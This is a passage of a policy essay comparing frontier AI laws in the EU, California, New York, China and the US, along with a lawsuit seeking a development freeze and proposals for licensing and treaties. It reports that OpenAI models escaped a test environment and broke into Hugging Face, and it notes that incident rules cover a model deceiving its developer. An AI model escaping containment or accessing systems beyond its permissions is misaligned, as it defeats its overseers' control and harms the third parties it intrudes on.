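| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Requests for information since August 2026 |
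| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No publicly known fine |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Duties begin in January 2027 |
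| China, generative AI measures | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Pass a security assessment, register, control content | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Cyberspace Administration of China | Hundreds of services registered, thousands of AI products penalised |
| US federal policy | None | None; companies volunteer for tests and audits | None | None | None |

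### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These companies must document their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above a tenth of that amount.

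In the European Commission's published text, *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. The Commission can therefore hear about a large training run before it finishes. The developer may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may add smaller models that it considers dangerous. Under *Article 55*, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

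The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model for its own tests. Article 93 lets it ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine under Article 101. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. That is 6 per cent of the most it plans to spend on capital projects in 2026, and probably less than losing its European customers would cost.

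These powers work best once a model is on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this gap by covering internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. But a company that trained a much stronger model and used it only to design the next one could argue that it had no obligations under the act yet.

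The Commission has started gently, calling technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It also notes there that most of the relevant developers have signed its voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives a slightly later date and puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

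The EU has few staff to enforce its AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported. If the models were still unreleased, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident because of the act's exemption for research.

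The EU has also postponed part of the act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, though models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

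### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also send summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally, a requirement that covers more of a company's internal work than most of the EU's rules do. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

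The law makes it an offence for a company to break its own framework. This gives legal force to the sort of promise companies made voluntarily at Seoul in 2024. But each company still writes its own framework and may change it, even to delete a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone is killed or injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the largest companies. Meta would spend that much on capital projects in under four minutes at the top of its planned range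 for 2026.

New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, lists the act among the laws already in effect, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature set its start date as 1 January 2027.

Both states' legislatures first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry campaigned against it. New York's bill, passed in June 2025, included a similar ban on releasing dangerous models, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine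 to $3 million.

### Registration in China

China has required companies to register generative AI services since August 2023. The rule applies to services that are open to the Chinese public and could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. A company must first assess the service's security, and officials can refuse to register it. Under a technical standard used in this process, the test bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, and the service should answer at least 90 per cent of a sample acceptably. Many of the questions concern political content, because the rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that could undermine state power.

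The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 AI services by the end of March 2025. It also runs large enforcement campaigns, and in June 2025 it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps and small programs that run inside other apps.

Of the five sets of rules, China's comes closest to a licensing system, but it covers only services offered to the public. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train as large a model as its chips allow, and the measures apply only when it offers the model to Chinese users.

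China's experience weakens the objection that requiring official approval before release would cripple an AI industry. China requires such approval, and its models have stayed close to the best American ones. But Chinese officials have mostly checked for forbidden speech, and a serious test for dangerous abilities could take much longer.

### Federal policy in Washington

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Koonin describes the federal actions that followed. In December 2025 Trump issued another order aimed at overriding state AI laws, though an executive order cannot do that by itself. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a single national standard. In June 2026 he created a voluntary scheme for companies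 to share models with federal evaluators. By its own terms, that order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The government did not publish the framework for the June scheme. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump in September to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives officials early access to models.

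On 29 September the White House announced an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company would adopt "robust internal controls" and hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would then review the internal and external auditors' findings. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest spenders on data centres, are not among the six.

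The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board review by then, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

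Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for breaking it. The companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors, who report to the companies' own boards. As Rugaber and colleagues noted, some of the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, but that would punish only the false statement, and the company could still sell the model.

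The accord might still lead to legislation. Its text says that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Congress would find it easier to require audits if auditors had already learned how to do them. On the day he signed it, however, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill that, according to Mills, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost a company about $91 million.

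### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Congress has not enacted such a freeze. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen, and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents them.

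The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they allege five unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and that the company found out only days later. The complaint also quotes executives' warnings of catastrophe.

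By mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. A private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, and a charity would find it hard to present a danger to all humanity as its own loss. Californian judges may also decline such cases when they think the legislature or a regulator should decide. But if the suit survives the companies' first objections, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about safety, which might influence legislators even if the claim failed.

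No statute in the table above clearly allows a regulator to stop a training run, but an order from the court could do so. The order would bind only the defendants, so their competitors in China and elsewhere could continue.

### Regulating uses and regulating the frontier

Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks the debate confuses two tasks. The first is regulating how people use AI within a country, for example in lending, medicine or policing. Koonin considers this feasible and notes that it has already begun. The second is restraining the development of ever more capable models around the world. Koonin argues that no country can do this alone, because researchers publish their methods, anyone can buy or rent computing power, and a finished model can be copied in seconds. A national regulator can make domestic companies more open and accountable,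 but the development of more capable models will continue worldwide.

The distinction fits the existing laws quite well. China regulates services to its public, and the EU's strongest powers concern its market. SB 53 and Article 55 fall in between. They apply to developers and cover some risks that arise during development, but they require companies to disclose and manage those risks without setting a limit. Koonin's proposal goes about as far. It would have American laboratories keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents for a government body that, like a bank examiner, stays in constant and confidential contact with the firm.

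His case against going further depends on the claim that AI development leaves nothing for an inspector to find. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account" are enough for a determined developer. That is true of modest models, and a small team can copy or adapt a published one, but it is much less true of frontier models, which require a very large data centre. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating that governments need to watch only five to ten companies. By his count, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

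Belfield says his argument holds only if AI progress keeps requiring more and more compute. If better methods, or training distributed across many small sites, changed that, Koonin's description would become more accurate. For now, most of the leading developers are under American law, and the United States has been getting most of the world's new AI computing power. An American law could therefore greatly affect frontier development without a treaty, though it could not stop slower foreign companies from reaching the same level later.

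Another argument for domestic rules is that they can be adopted faster than international agreements. California passed SB 53 in about nine months and put its duties into effect three months later, while governments needed decades to agree on chemical inspections. A national regulator also acquires expertise that negotiators lack, because companies must answer its questions. If it set a limit, other governments could see what the limit cost and whether companies evaded it, much as the American aerosol ban showed that industry could manage without CFCs in sprays. No government has yet tried a limit on frontier AI, so there is no such evidence for it.

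### Would the companies move?

Opponents of strict regulation often warn that companies will leave. Koonin says a bank cannot escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He gives no example of a frontier developer that has done so.

The nearest example is Manus, a smaller company that built an AI agent on top of other firms' models. It moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, apparently partly because of American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. Manus could leave easily because it owned no frontier model and no large data centres.

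Frontier developers have threatened to leave markets but have mostly stayed. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and refused to sign the code of practice the next year, but it kept its European business. Withholding a product deprives customers of it, but the developer remains subject to the law of its home country.

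SB 53 has not driven the big AI laboratories out of California. This is weak evidence that regulation does not drive companies away, because publishing a document and reporting accidents is a small burden for them. A ban on training above a certain size would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

AI companies would also find it much harder to move abroad, because they would have to leave their data centres behind. In many countries, a company that wanted to rebuild would need American permission to import advanced chips. The large data centre that OpenAI and its partners planned in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, for example, depended on Washington approving the chips. An American government serious about a domestic limit could refuse such licences. Moving only the headquarters would achieve little, because the EU's law applies to products offered in the EU wherever the company is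 based, and an American law could cover any data centre in the United States.

Companies can move new investment abroad more easily than existing sites. Trump suggested in September that companies would have to build overseas if local opposition to data centres continued. A strict American law could also shift the industry overseas over five or ten years, provided that Washington kept approving chip exports and host countries had enough electricity.

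Koonin's third option, open-sourcing, is more worrying than relocation because no regulator can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. A developer that expected a ban could publish first, although it would be giving away its most valuable asset.

### Foreign rivals, repeal and lobbying

The risk of losing ground to foreign developers is more serious than the risk of losing companies. If the United States stopped its developers, Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind, could catch up, though perhaps more slowly without new American models to copy. Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western companies "strategic abdication", because he would rather have the most advanced AI developed by firms that answer to courts and voters.

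This objection applies much more to a long halt than to the existing laws. Testing and reporting take days or weeks, and companies sometimes accept such delays when no law requires them to. OpenAI, for example, stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord. A domestic rule can slow every American company a little without changing who leads. If it slowed them more, they would give up their lead unless an agreement also bound China.

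Domestic rules can also disappear quickly. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that frontier AI regulation had become government policy in the United States. Four months later Trump revoked the order on which much of that policy rested, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Governments can leave treaties too, but they usually have to give notice and face the other members. Koonin expects any limit on development to be unpopular because so many people would lose by it, including doctors and farmers as well as the companies. He doubts that any administration could sustain one, and the same difficulty would apply to a limit set by treaty.

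Companies have reason to lobby hard while the rules are unsettled. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, far more than the arms makers of the 1920s spent on the lobbyist William Shearer. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic, however, supported California's SB 53. Bills that require disclosure have passed, but those that would have let officials block the release of a model have failed so far.

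### Domestic licences as groundwork for a treaty

Belfield treats national regulation and international agreement as stages of one plan. A government would first require companies to notify it of frontier training runs. Later it would ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plants must provide. Eventually companies would need the regulator's approval before each run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

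Auditors would collect anonymous reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One method is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run would fail to answer in time, and the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. A company that broke the rules could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

An international agency would then check that national regulators were doing their jobs, and countries without a certified system could not import the chips. Nuclear safeguards and supplier rules work together in a similar way. National licensing would come before the treaty, whereas the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before it had an implementing law. With licensing already in place, a government could carry out a treaty by changing a number in the licence.

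Domestic licensing could also help negotiations. A government that knew about every large training run on its territory could keep its promises to other states. Companies under a strict law at home would have a reason to want their foreign competitors under the same one, as DuPont eventually did. The Council of Europe's convention lets governments choose their own measures for private companies, so it puts little pressure on them to introduce licensing.

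Existing laws provide some of what an international agreement would need. The EU receives notice of large training runs, California receives reports on models in internal use, and Chinese officials are used to examining services before release. But the thresholds differ, China's does not depend on compute, and no regulator can refuse a training run. The gap is widest in the United States. Only the federal government can conclude treaties, not California or New York, and it has no law requiring companies even to tell it that a training run has begun.
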